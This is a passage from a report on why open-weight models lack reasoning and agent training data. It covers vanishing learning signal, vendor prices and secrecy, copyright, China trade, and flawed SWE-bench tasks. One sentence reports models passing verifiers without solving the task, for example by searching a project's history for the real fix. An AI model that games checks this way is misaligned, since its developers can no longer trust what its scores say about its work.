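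Other teams report similar losses. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a set of roughly 20,000 problems from competition books and puzzle sites. The team had 4,325 left after removing proofs, problems whose answers a program couldn't check, and problems that a strong model solved in at least six of eight attempts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that the processed version of Big-Math contains only questions whose answers a standard program can parse.

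Rewriting can make the answers to some problems easier to check, though. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes using a language model to rewrite questions so that their answers are whole numbers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The resulting 17,000 problems make a better training set than many larger ones. Huang and colleagues removed benchmark questions from several sets and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each. The model's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 18.6 to 29.3 with DAPO's problems, but only to 25.0 with a set of 220,000.

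### Why a solved problem stops teaching

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, with its DeepSeekMath model in 2024. This is the group-based method described earlier, in which a problem teaches nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. (The original version also divides each advantage by the spread of the scores.)

Let *p* be the model's chance of solving a problem on any one attempt, and *n* the number of attempts. All of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group, and so of a useful signal, is

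*P* = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for eight attempts. The last column gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure, calculated with the formula 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

| Success rate | Chance of a useful signal in 8 attempts | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
| 80% or 20% | 83% | 5 |
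| 95% or 5% | 34% | 20 |
| 99% or 1% | 8% | 100 |

A thousand problems give about 992 useful groups when a model solves each of them half the time, but only about 77 once the model has improved enough to solve each of them 99 percent of the time.

A developer can generate more attempts per problem. If the model's success rate is 99 percent, going from 8 attempts to 64, the number DeepSeek used in its original GRPO run, raises the chance of getting both right and wrong answers from 8 to 47 percent, but takes eight times the computation. A developer can also discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keep drawing problems until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the score of DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. But the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept growing during training, so more problems had to be drawn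 to fill each new batch.

A model guessing on a multiple-choice question with five options is right 20 percent of the time. By the formula, this produces a mixed group in 83 percent of cases, and training then rewards the lucky guesses. Huang and colleagues turned the multiple-choice questions in two sources into open ones, and the average score of a small model trained on them rose from 14.2 to 14.8 with one source and from 15.0 to 16.4 with the other. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes a broader filter for guessable problems, which drops any problem that a small model gets right in eight tries without writing out its reasoning.

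### How much is left for current models?

Even small models have little left to learn from the older sets. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model try each of MATH's 7,500 training problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times. Further reinforcement learning on the full set raised its average score on five benchmarks only from 40.6 to 40.9. The same training on 2,147 problems that the model solved about half the time, taken from a harder set, raised the average to 44.0.

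In October, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a more current measurement in *MagicBeanStalk*. They pooled about 78,000 problems from four public sources and gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, eight attempts at each. The model solved only 12.2 percent of the problems, about 9,500, on some attempts but not others. It never solved 6.3 percent and always solved the rest. Training on the whole pool raised its average on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

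A stronger model would start to solve some of the roughly 4,900 problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved, and these would become useful. But no other problems in the pool would become useful this way, and not all of these are hard. Some may have wrong reference answers. Others may only need a higher length limit, because a model that reaches the limit before finishing gets no credit. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a harder part of the pool, the share of problems that the model never solved fell from 33.1 to 10.6 percent.

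The strongest models of late 2026 are well past this point. Kim and colleagues wrote in January that frontier models were already close to full marks on MATH and the AIME, performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For such models, nearly every public competition problem now belongs in the bottom row of the table. New competitions add too few problems to replace them. The AIME, for example, adds 30 a year.

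"Run out" is slightly too strong, because problems that a model rarely gets wrong can still be useful for training. Kim and colleagues got more from MATH by starting the model partway through one of its own rare wrong attempts, so that it had to recover from the mistake. This worked slightly better than the 2,147 fresh problems, with an average of 44.5. The method needs at least one wrong attempt, so it couldn't use the 2,455 problems that the model had solved every time. Lu and colleagues propose the other obvious remedy, which is to have models write new problems.

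Using harder problems isn't a simple solution either. *Structure Over Scale* cites evidence that, for a fixed budget, GRPO gains most from examples that are difficult for the starting model. However, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on a full dataset mostly improved performance on problems that were already easy, with little gain on hard ones. Training on hard problems alone helped the model solve new ones when it had several tries, but over a long run the model began to forget how to solve easier ones. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems across a range of difficulty, matched to their current model.

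### Proofs and open-ended questions

Proof problems are even scarcer. Suppose the school from the earlier example wants to know the smallest number of boxes of 24 pencils it can share equally among 27 classes. A model can find the answer, 9, by trying a few values, and a program can check it. Mathematicians would rather see a proof that only multiples of 9 work. A proof question already states the conclusion, so the grader has to judge the argument and can't just compare the last line with a reference answer.

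Checking a proof is much harder than matching a number. One unjustified step can invalidate a proof, and a correct proof may look nothing like the reference. Human experts can grade proofs, but not the many thousands of attempts in a training run. A language model can grade that many, but if it accepts a persuasive false proof, reinforcement learning will teach the model being trained to write more of them. Formal proof checkers are reliable, but a person or a program must first translate the problem into the checker's language without changing its meaning.

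Builders of public datasets usually leave proofs out to avoid the difficulty. Nemotron-Math excludes problems whose main purpose is to prove a theorem, and the dataset in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* does the same. Builders also leave out some open-ended questions. The filter in *Prefix Sliding* removes questions containing words such as "How" and "Explain", because a program can't easily verify the answers.

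The collections that do include proofs show how little suitable material there is. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) draws on IMO problems back to 1959, shortlists, regional olympiads and 40 years of the AIME, which together came to 2,500 problems. The method produced acceptable reasoning traces for 1,352 of the proof problems. For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA worked with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu to create 200 new problems. These form a public benchmark, so a model trained on them can no longer be fairly tested on it.

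Finished proofs are easier to find. *OctoLong* (2026) uses 99,361 samples from Nemotron-Math-Proofs-v2, a public dataset of proofs, assessments of those proofs, and checks on the assessments. A model can imitate such proofs, but its own proofs still need a trustworthy grader.

Research-level problems may not have known answers. ResearchMath-14K has 14,056 problems from 1,233 sources, along with 220,000 unverified attempts by models. Fine-tuning on these attempts still raised scores by 4.0 points on average across three model families and five benchmarks, so hard problems can be useful without known answers. But an answer matcher can't check a new attempt without a reference answer, so most of these problems can't be used in the kind of reinforcement learning that most needs hard problems.

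## Why do the companies that hold reasoning data keep it private?

Hard problems with checkable answers are scarce in public sources, but a company with enough money can pay people to write new ones. The leading AI developers buy such problems in bulk, along with environments and worked solutions, and publish very little of what they buy. They seldom say publicly why, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from prices, contracts and court cases.

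### Expert-written data is expensive

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, began with recruitment software and now hires specialists to write and grade training material. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from model developers. The Information, a technology news site, took these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised them in Chinese. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $410 million in six months. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a $750 million funding round in November that valued the company at $20 billion.

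The contractors are expensive because many of them could earn well elsewhere. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements in October. The most detailed prices for finished products come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) adds a price for copies of websites, and *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人Pro, 2026) gives prices from the Chinese market, converted here at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

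| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of an attorney's time | $400 | PYMNTS |
| An hour of a condensed matter physicist's time | $170 | PYMNTS |
| An hour of a software engineer's time | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Working copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Working copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
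| One record of a user's actions (China) | $150 to $440 | 硅星人Pro |
| One work task recorded in full (China) | about $1,500 | 硅星人Pro |

The largest labs can afford this. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next twelve months. That same month, Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. Barber and Denain point out that such sums are small compared with computing costs, citing a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

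Open projects spend far less. Extracting DeepMath-103K's 95,000 problems from existing sources cost $138,000 in model fees. It also took a good deal of GPU time. Commissioning the same number of tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $19 million and $190 million. A forum question with a checked answer is much simpler than a simulated office task, but the difference in cost helps explain why public projects mostly filter and rewrite existing material.

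High cost explains why few others can make reasoning data, but it is a weaker explanation for secrecy than it looks. Once a lab has paid for a dataset, it can post a copy for almost nothing and still keep its own. The cost gives the lab a reason to keep the data private only if somebody else's free copy would hurt the lab.

### A published dataset helps competitors

A company that published its reasoning data would probably help its competitors, because any number of companies can train on the same file. The data is also easy to copy. The 105,000 prompts that Ai2 used for reinforcement learning would fit on a memory stick. Even unpublished data can leak. In March 2026 Mercor suffered a security breach involving four terabytes of data, according to 硅星人Pro, and Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses the breach as a sign that the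 American advantage in specialised data is vanishing rapidly.

A fairly small dataset can be valuable. In September Mercor published a guide on how specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to further train Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1 to 27.3 percent. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, 1,928 tasks would cost between about $400,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor has an interest in a good result, and a buyer would want to know how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

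A rival that copied the data would still have to pay for training. Barber and Denain quote an estimate from Mechanize, an environment vendor, that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost. The rivals best placed to gain from a published dataset are therefore those that already have plenty of computing power.

Contracts are better evidence of how much labs value secrecy. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Part of the premium replaces lost sales, since a vendor that could have sold a task to five labs must charge one lab five times as much to earn the same revenue. But the buyer gets the same task either way, so it would have little reason to pay the premium unless it wanted to keep the task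 from others.

Vendors commonly sell datasets both to a single lab and to several customers. A vice-president of Mercor told 硅星人Pro that the company designs some datasets with one lab for its exclusive use, and sells others to several customers so that they share the cost of the experts. Kourabi and Patel found that most environment companies keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Datasets sold to several customers stay private too, because a vendor can't keep selling data that a customer has put online.

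Labs also want to hide what they are working on. Scale AI was one of the industry's largest data suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025, several other labs mostly stopped using it. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to fear that Meta would see which data those labs wanted most. Barber and Denain list confidentiality among the reasons labs have brought more data work in-house, along with avoiding the vendor's markup.

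A lab may have reasons to withhold even the problems that have become too easy for its own models. Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse purchased copies of websites for later models. A problem that is too easy for the strongest model may also still be useful for training a weaker one, so publishing it could help a competitor catch up.

### Publishing invites legal claims

The MATH benchmark shows the legal risk of publishing reasoning data. It includes contest problems and solutions from the website of Art of Problem Solving, a company that sells mathematics books and courses. In January 2025 the company sent a copyright notice to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, and Hugging Face disabled the original dataset page. Copies remained elsewhere, and Olmo 3's midtraining data, published later that year, still drew on MATH's training problems. The notice could only target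 a public page, so it did not affect companies that had the same problems in private training sets.

American courts have given developers partial protection for training. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same district decided in Meta's favour because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Earlier that year a judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of cases. No appeals court had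 settled the question by the end of 2025.

These rulings concern copying for training. A developer that posts the same text for anyone to download is distributing copies, and would need a separate defence. So a company can have a fairly good legal case for training on a textbook's worked solutions but a poor one for publishing them.

Naming the training data can also help a plaintiff, even if the company hasn't released the data. When authors sued Meta in July 2023, they cited Meta's paper on its first Llama model, which named a collection of pirated books among the training data. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, did not name its datasets.

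Secrecy offers limited protection once a lawsuit begins. Anthropic had never published its library of pirated books, but the details came out through the lawsuit over it. The legal risk also hasn't stopped the teams behind MegaMath and similar corpora from publishing hundreds of billions of tokens of other people's web pages. A large company probably has more to fear from publishing than a university group, because it has more money for a claimant to pursue.

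Copyright is a plausible reason for withholding web text, books and contest problems. It is a much weaker reason for withholding tasks that a lab has commissioned, because the lab can obtain the rights in the contract. Some purchased data raises a different legal problem, which is privacy. 硅星人Pro describes a Chinese vendor, Humanlaya, that looks for the internal records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak. Humanlaya uses the companies' emails, chats and business records to build simulated workplaces. Publishing that material could expose former employees and customers who never agreed to it.

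### Why give away the weights but not the data?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all release model weights but withhold their reasoning data, probably because they have more to lose by releasing the data. Free weights attract users and outside developers, and the company can still charge for running the model. A newer model usually replaces the released one within months, but the company can reuse the data to train the next model, and outsiders can't recover it from the weights. If some of the data came from a competitor's closed model, publishing it might also reveal that the company breached that model's terms of use.

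DeepSeek publishes its methods in unusual detail, including those for its mathematical corpus, but does not release the data. An unnamed insider told 硅星人Pro that 90 percent of DeepSeek's researchers work on data and few work on algorithms. Even if that is exaggerated, publishing the data would give away much more of the staff's work than publishing a new algorithm does. The company also has a position dedicated to buying data.

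Alibaba has more visible legal reasons to keep its data private, since the second version of its mathematical corpus includes books, which are risky to redistribute. It has also bought more data from outside suppliers this year, according to 硅星人Pro. In September UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million, and Alibaba was rumoured to be the lead investor. If Alibaba invests, it will have little reason to release such data for free.

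Accounts differ on how much Moonshot buys from outside vendors. A data vendor told 硅星人Pro that the company rarely does so. Kourabi and Patel believe that the American vendor Surge AI sells environments to Moonshot and to another Chinese developer, Z.ai, and that these were a huge help in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Neither account rests on published documents, and both could be true if a few purchases mattered a great deal. Moonshot's reason for withholding data would depend on which account is closer to the truth, because it could lawfully publish tasks that its own staff wrote but probably not tasks licensed from Surge.

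Chinese developers may soon have less choice about whether to release their data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about restricting transfers of important training data out of the country. Such a rule could make it illegal to post that data on an international site.

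### Chinese labs buy from American vendors

Forbes has reported that the six largest Chinese AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Dagher cited the figure in early September, and it drew more attention in November after ChinaTalk published an investigation of the trade. According to EconoTimes, Forbes got the figure secondhand from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

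About 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter came from China, according to a New York Post report relayed by 观察者网 in *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Mercor's total revenue that quarter was probably between $307 million, half of its six-month total, and $500 million, three months at the rate it had reached by June. Two percent of that would be $6 million to $10 million, or at most $40 million a year. In December, Mercor's chief executive put the share at under 1 percent, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

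If the $500 million estimate is right, other vendors must receive more than nine-tenths of the money. Surge could account for a good part of it, since its revenue was about $1.2 billion in 2024. ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs, including Surge, Turing, AfterQuery and Invisible, but its evidence varied in strength and didn't establish that all nine had sold environments. The exact total is therefore doubtful, but there is better evidence that the trade exists. Mercor has confirmed that it has Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

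Some of these products are standard datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers. Forbes reported that they may save Chinese labs time in testing training methods. An open-weight Chinese model and a closed American one may therefore have been trained partly on the same private data, which isn't released with either model.

Data vendors' sales to Chinese developers face political opposition. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, has argued that vendors with Chinese customers shouldn't receive American government contracts. Dagher proposes banning direct sales to listed Chinese developers, with an exemption for datasets that are already publicly available. Such a ban would hurt Chinese labs most in the short run. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2 who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, saw almost no data industry there comparable to the American one. UniPat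 and its competitors are trying to build one. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and win more customers in the region, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Firms that gain from publishing

Some companies do better by giving data away, because it increases demand for something else they sell. NVIDIA sells chips, and a team that trains on its free datasets needs hardware. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power, publishes its environments and runs a public hub where others can share theirs. Kourabi and Patel mention Prime Intellect as an exception among environment companies.

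Data vendors publish too, but mainly as advertising. UniPat has publicised ExpertEval, a test built from 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law, each with about 22 scoring criteria, and SaaS-Bench, a test of 106 tasks in 23 business applications. Tests like these show customers what the vendor can make, but they add little to the public supply of training data.

Open weights, on the other hand, are good for a data vendor's business. Foody writes that companies can take a capable open model and train it further for a fraction of what a leading lab spends, with Mercor supplying the data and the evaluation. Free models can therefore bring Mercor customers, while a free dataset as good as Mercor's would compete with its main product.

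## Why is there so little public data for training agents?

Companies keep the environments they buy private, but that doesn't explain why the public had so few to begin with. Companies also withheld their collections of mathematical web pages, and open projects largely caught up by mining the same archive the companies had used. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that agent training has no such archive. Hall writes for Open Athena, which develops the open-data Marin models, so the shortage he describes affects his own colleagues.

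### Documents and tasks

Hall's argument starts with pretraining, which uses documents that people had already published in enormous numbers for their own reasons. Wikipedia's editors wanted an encyclopedia, and Stack Exchange's users wanted answers to their questions. Cleaning web text is hard work, but the text already exists. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes. Roughly 60 percent of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl.

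Agents are trained on tasks, and Hall's next premise is that ordinary work leaves no repeatable record of them. Suppose a clerk settles a disputed invoice. The clerk reads some emails, asks a colleague, and learns halfway through that the customer wanted something else. Afterward the corrected invoice survives, but nobody can recreate the situation the clerk started in. This makes the work unusable for reinforcement learning, where the model has to attempt each task many times from the same starting point.

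To make a training task for an agent, someone has to preserve the task's environment, intent and tools, then add a verifier. Much of this information was never written down, so filtering existing text can't recover it. Hall therefore compares this work to manufacturing, whereas preparing web text is closer to curation.

Hall applies this argument to post-training in general, which is too broad. A mathematics problem needs no world or tools, and DeepMath-103K got most of its problems by filtering and rewriting forum posts. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked solutions, which are a kind of document. The argument is much stronger for agents, because their tasks need all four parts.

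### One software task

SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, has a function that finds the values of *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the root *x* = 0 whenever *p* divides *a*, for example when *n* = 5, *a* = 289 and *p* = 17. A programmer fixed the bug, and the report and the fix later became a task of the kind used to train agents.

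The world is SymPy's code just before the fix, with matching versions of Python and other packages. A container, which is a packaged copy of a computer system, can restore all of this to the same state every time. The intent is the user's report. The tools are a command line and whatever the agent can run from it. The verifier is a set of tests, hidden from the agent, that the programmer submitted with the fix. They fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has repaired it, and SymPy's other tests must keep passing.

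Programmers had saved all these pieces for their own purposes. They keep old versions so they can undo mistakes, and they write tests to check that later changes don't break earlier ones. Hall considers software the one important exception to the rule that work leaves no repeatable record, and he thinks this is why AI agents came to software first.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Even in software, few records make usable tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark for coding models.

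| Stage | Left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 100% |
| Accepted by the project, linked to a reported issue, and with changes to the tests | 11,407 | 12.2% |
| Code runs, and the fix turns at least one failing test into a passing one | 2,294 | 2.5% |

A pull request needs a linked issue to make its intent clear and tests to verify a solution. The next filter removed tasks whose software environment no longer worked. Jimenez and colleagues wrote installation instructions by hand for each release of each project, ran the tests before and after the fix, and lost about half of the candidates to errors. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions that the fix itself had introduced, since an agent can't guess the names a programmer chose. The yield varied a lot between projects. About 5 percent of pull requests to Django, a popular web framework,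 became tasks, compared with less than half a percent of those to Flask, a smaller one.

Researchers can collect more data by relaxing the conditions, but that data is less useful. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects by no longer requiring tests. A model can imitate the fixes in those examples, but without tests, the examples provide no way to score the model's own attempts.

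Many of the 2,294 tasks were still faulty. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen a random sample of 1,699, with three of them reviewing each task independently. Only 500 passed, and these became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10 percent of these were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious faults, which is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole set.

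The SymPy task was among the faulty ones. The programmer's pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the missing root. Models often made the requested repair but failed the tests for the other two issues, so using a verifier like this in training would penalise correct work.

The audit examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could easily have missed tasks with tests so weak that models pass with incomplete work. Even by the audit's own figures, at most 418 of the 1,699 sampled tasks were sound. At that rate, all of SWE-bench would contain about 560 sound tasks, or one for every 165 pull requests.

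Newer collections have the same problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which takes longer and more realistic tasks from project histories, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The paper's explanation fits Hall's argument well. Programmers wrote the issues and tests for each other, often during long discussions, and the tests check one particular change. Neither was meant to define what counts as a correct solution.

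Automation has at least made it possible to collect many more tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes starting with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 projects and ending with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. That is 14 times as many tasks as SWE-bench has, and about one for every 920 pull requests.

### What this does to the price

Checking probably accounts for most of the cost of a good task. OpenAI's 2024 screening took about 5,100 reviews to produce 500 tasks, or about ten reviews for each task kept. If each review took half an hour and the developer earned $120 an hour, the highest rate recently advertised for software engineers, checking would cost about $600 per task. That is within the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain reported for a whole task, and it doesn't include the work of building one.

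People in the industry told Barber and Denain much the same. One founder said the number one bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that finding experts is easier than managing them. Verifiers seldom work at the first attempt because models find ways to pass without solving the task, for example by searching a project's saved history for the real fix. Like mathematics problems, tasks also become less useful as models learn to solve them. One researcher suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time, and several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before using a task.

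### Why law, medicine and office work have no equivalent

Programmers work with files, and thousands of software projects publish theirs. The information an office worker uses is spread across email, a messaging program, an accounting system and other people's memories, and most of it is confidential. Lawyers' correspondence with clients and hospitals' patient records are mostly confidential too.

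Builders therefore have to make their own copy of a product. A good copy of a product like Slack reportedly costs $300,000, which is $1,000 per task even when spread across 300 tasks. Cheap copies are common, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that most people just have a model generate a buggy website that isn't useful. Builders can't always train on the real product either. Amazon, for instance, blocks most AI agents from its site.

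Verifiers are even scarcer. Law firms have nothing like a software test suite that already runs after every change. A contract may look fine until a dispute several years later, and a doctor can't return a patient to the same starting point to see whether another treatment works better. So someone has to write scoring criteria for each task, and a model or a person has to apply them.

Skills learned on software tasks carry over to other fields to some extent. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on coding and computer-use tasks. Its score rose from 9.3 to 44.0 percent on a test of financial research, and from 6.8 to 47.8 percent on a test with medical records. Part of that gain is probably skill in operating the command-line setup used for testing, which smaller Qwen3 models handled badly before training. The result still suggests that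 open developers can make some progress in other fields without data from them.

### What open projects have built

Little information about training agents is public, even for models whose weights are. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published more than 50 pages on its V4 model, with two paragraphs on the training data. Their own project releases example traces for fine-tuning and some tasks for reinforcement learning. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) released environments in which an agent works through a command line. Ai2 released the search environments behind DR Tulu 2 and DR-Anything, the program that generates them.

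| Project | Released | How the tasks were made | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 100,000 traces | Four existing or generated sources, one expanded by a model | Qwen3-32B rises from 22.8 to 44.8, averaged over seven agent benchmarks |
| TMax | 13,565 environments | Written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, repaired by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5 9B rises from 20.5 to 29.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
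| DR Tulu 2 | Search environments and their generator | Generated from document collections | A model with 4 billion parameters beats the best earlier open research agent by 9.7 points over ten benchmarks |

Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 traces from each. On a sample of SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the best source scored 32 percent, and the one trained on the source ranked last scored zero. The team chose four sources: two of software issues, one of forum questions about everyday computing, and one of forum questions about Tezos, a cryptocurrency. Widening the mix to 16 sources made the final model worse, so few of the many public tasks were good.

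The project also ran short of distinct tasks. Generating more traces for the same tasks stopped helping between 32,000 and 100,000 examples. The Tezos forum had only 997 different questions. When a model rewrote these into more than 21,000 versions, scores rose again, by 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 hand-made terminal tasks. The gain is rather surprising because the rewriting added no new underlying problems.

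For reinforcement learning, the best of eight sources was the least realistic. It consists of programming-contest problems rewritten as single Python functions with automatic tests. Solutions run to about 20 lines, and the agent never has to explore a large project. Yet this source beat two collections built from real software projects, perhaps because every task runs in the same simple setup and nothing in it goes out of date. Raoof and colleagues made this comparison only on a model with 8 billion parameters.

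Ivison and colleagues generated tasks from scratch, without using existing projects. A program picked a combination of features, such as field, skill, difficulty and type of user, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a matching task with files and tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the results and judged that 76.4 percent of the verifiers were too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9 percent of the tasks gave away the answer. It repaired what it could, and the team dropped the rest.

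The repairs account for only a quarter of the gain from the repaired set. Training on the unrepaired tasks raised the 9-billion-parameter model's Terminal-Bench score to 27.3. TMax's lead over other public sets is also small. Training on two of them with the same method gave scores of 28.8 and 28.4, within the margin of error of TMax's score.

Other groups have focused on helping people share environments. Prime Intellect opened a public hub in August 2025, and according to its *Environments Hub* (2025), more than 30 researchers and companies contributed during a private trial. The company offered bounties for environments it wanted, partly to train its own open model. Two months later, Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) introduced OpenEnv, a joint project with Meta that gives environments a common interface. Any training program that supports this interface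 can start, step through and reset any compatible environment.

A committee that includes NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and Mercor now runs OpenEnv. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), the project leaves the definition of rewards to other software. That is a sensible division of labour, but OpenEnv therefore makes environments easier to exchange without supplying the reward definitions, which are the hardest part to get right. The project has not yet added its planned automatic checks of environment quality.

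### Does machine generation answer Hall?

DR Tulu 2 is the best evidence against a lasting shortage. It came out six weeks after Hall's essay and casts doubt on his sharp division between documents and tasks. A research agent's environment is a collection of documents, and plenty of those are public. DR-Anything turns such a collection and a few seeds, such as names or facts, into questions, scoring criteria and a local search engine. In one comparison, search fees were $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 in simulation, and the average wait for search fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. Ai2 found no loss in performance when the trained agent moved to the live web. As few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new kind of research task.

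The method suits research tasks because reading a document doesn't change it. When an agent sends an email or moves an appointment, other people react, and a simulation has to generate their reactions. Public documents contain much less of the information needed to do this.

Developers don't always need a stronger model to generate training tasks. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B write, audit and repair 3,100 tasks for its own training, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 20.5 to 27.3. They suggest that setting a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. If that holds for larger models, a developer could keep using its own model to make new tasks as the model improves.

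So far, though, the gains have been mostly in small models. Training on the TMax environments raised a 4-billion-parameter model's Terminal-Bench score from 15.5 to 24.6, but a 27-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 43.6 to 43.9, which is within the margin of error. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports, after large-scale tests, that open terminal environments are abundant but often have unreliable verifiers and are too easy for frontier models to learn much from. Its remedy is to evolve each generation of environments into a harder one.

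Open developers still report a shortage. In late October, Feuer (2026) wrote in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new labs get round this by buying closed datasets. Feuer helped lead OpenThoughts-Agent and now works on Marin, so he knows the public collections well. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, published a month later, Lambert (2026) listed open environments among the field's most neglected research questions, although he had worked on TMax himself.

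Hall is right that there was no existing stock of agent tasks, and machine generation is a form of the manufacturing he describes. It has made tasks cheap to produce for terminal work and document research, at least for small models. For office work, law and medicine, a generator would have to invent the records that companies and hospitals keep private, and open developers have little real material to check the result against.

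## How far behind are open-weight models, and how much of the lag is due to data?

The best open-weight models can do roughly what the best closed models could do three to ten months earlier, depending mostly on which tests are used. The developers of the leading open-weight models train them on private data, so this lag doesn't measure the effect of lacking public data. Estimating that effect requires different comparisons.

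### Measuring the lag

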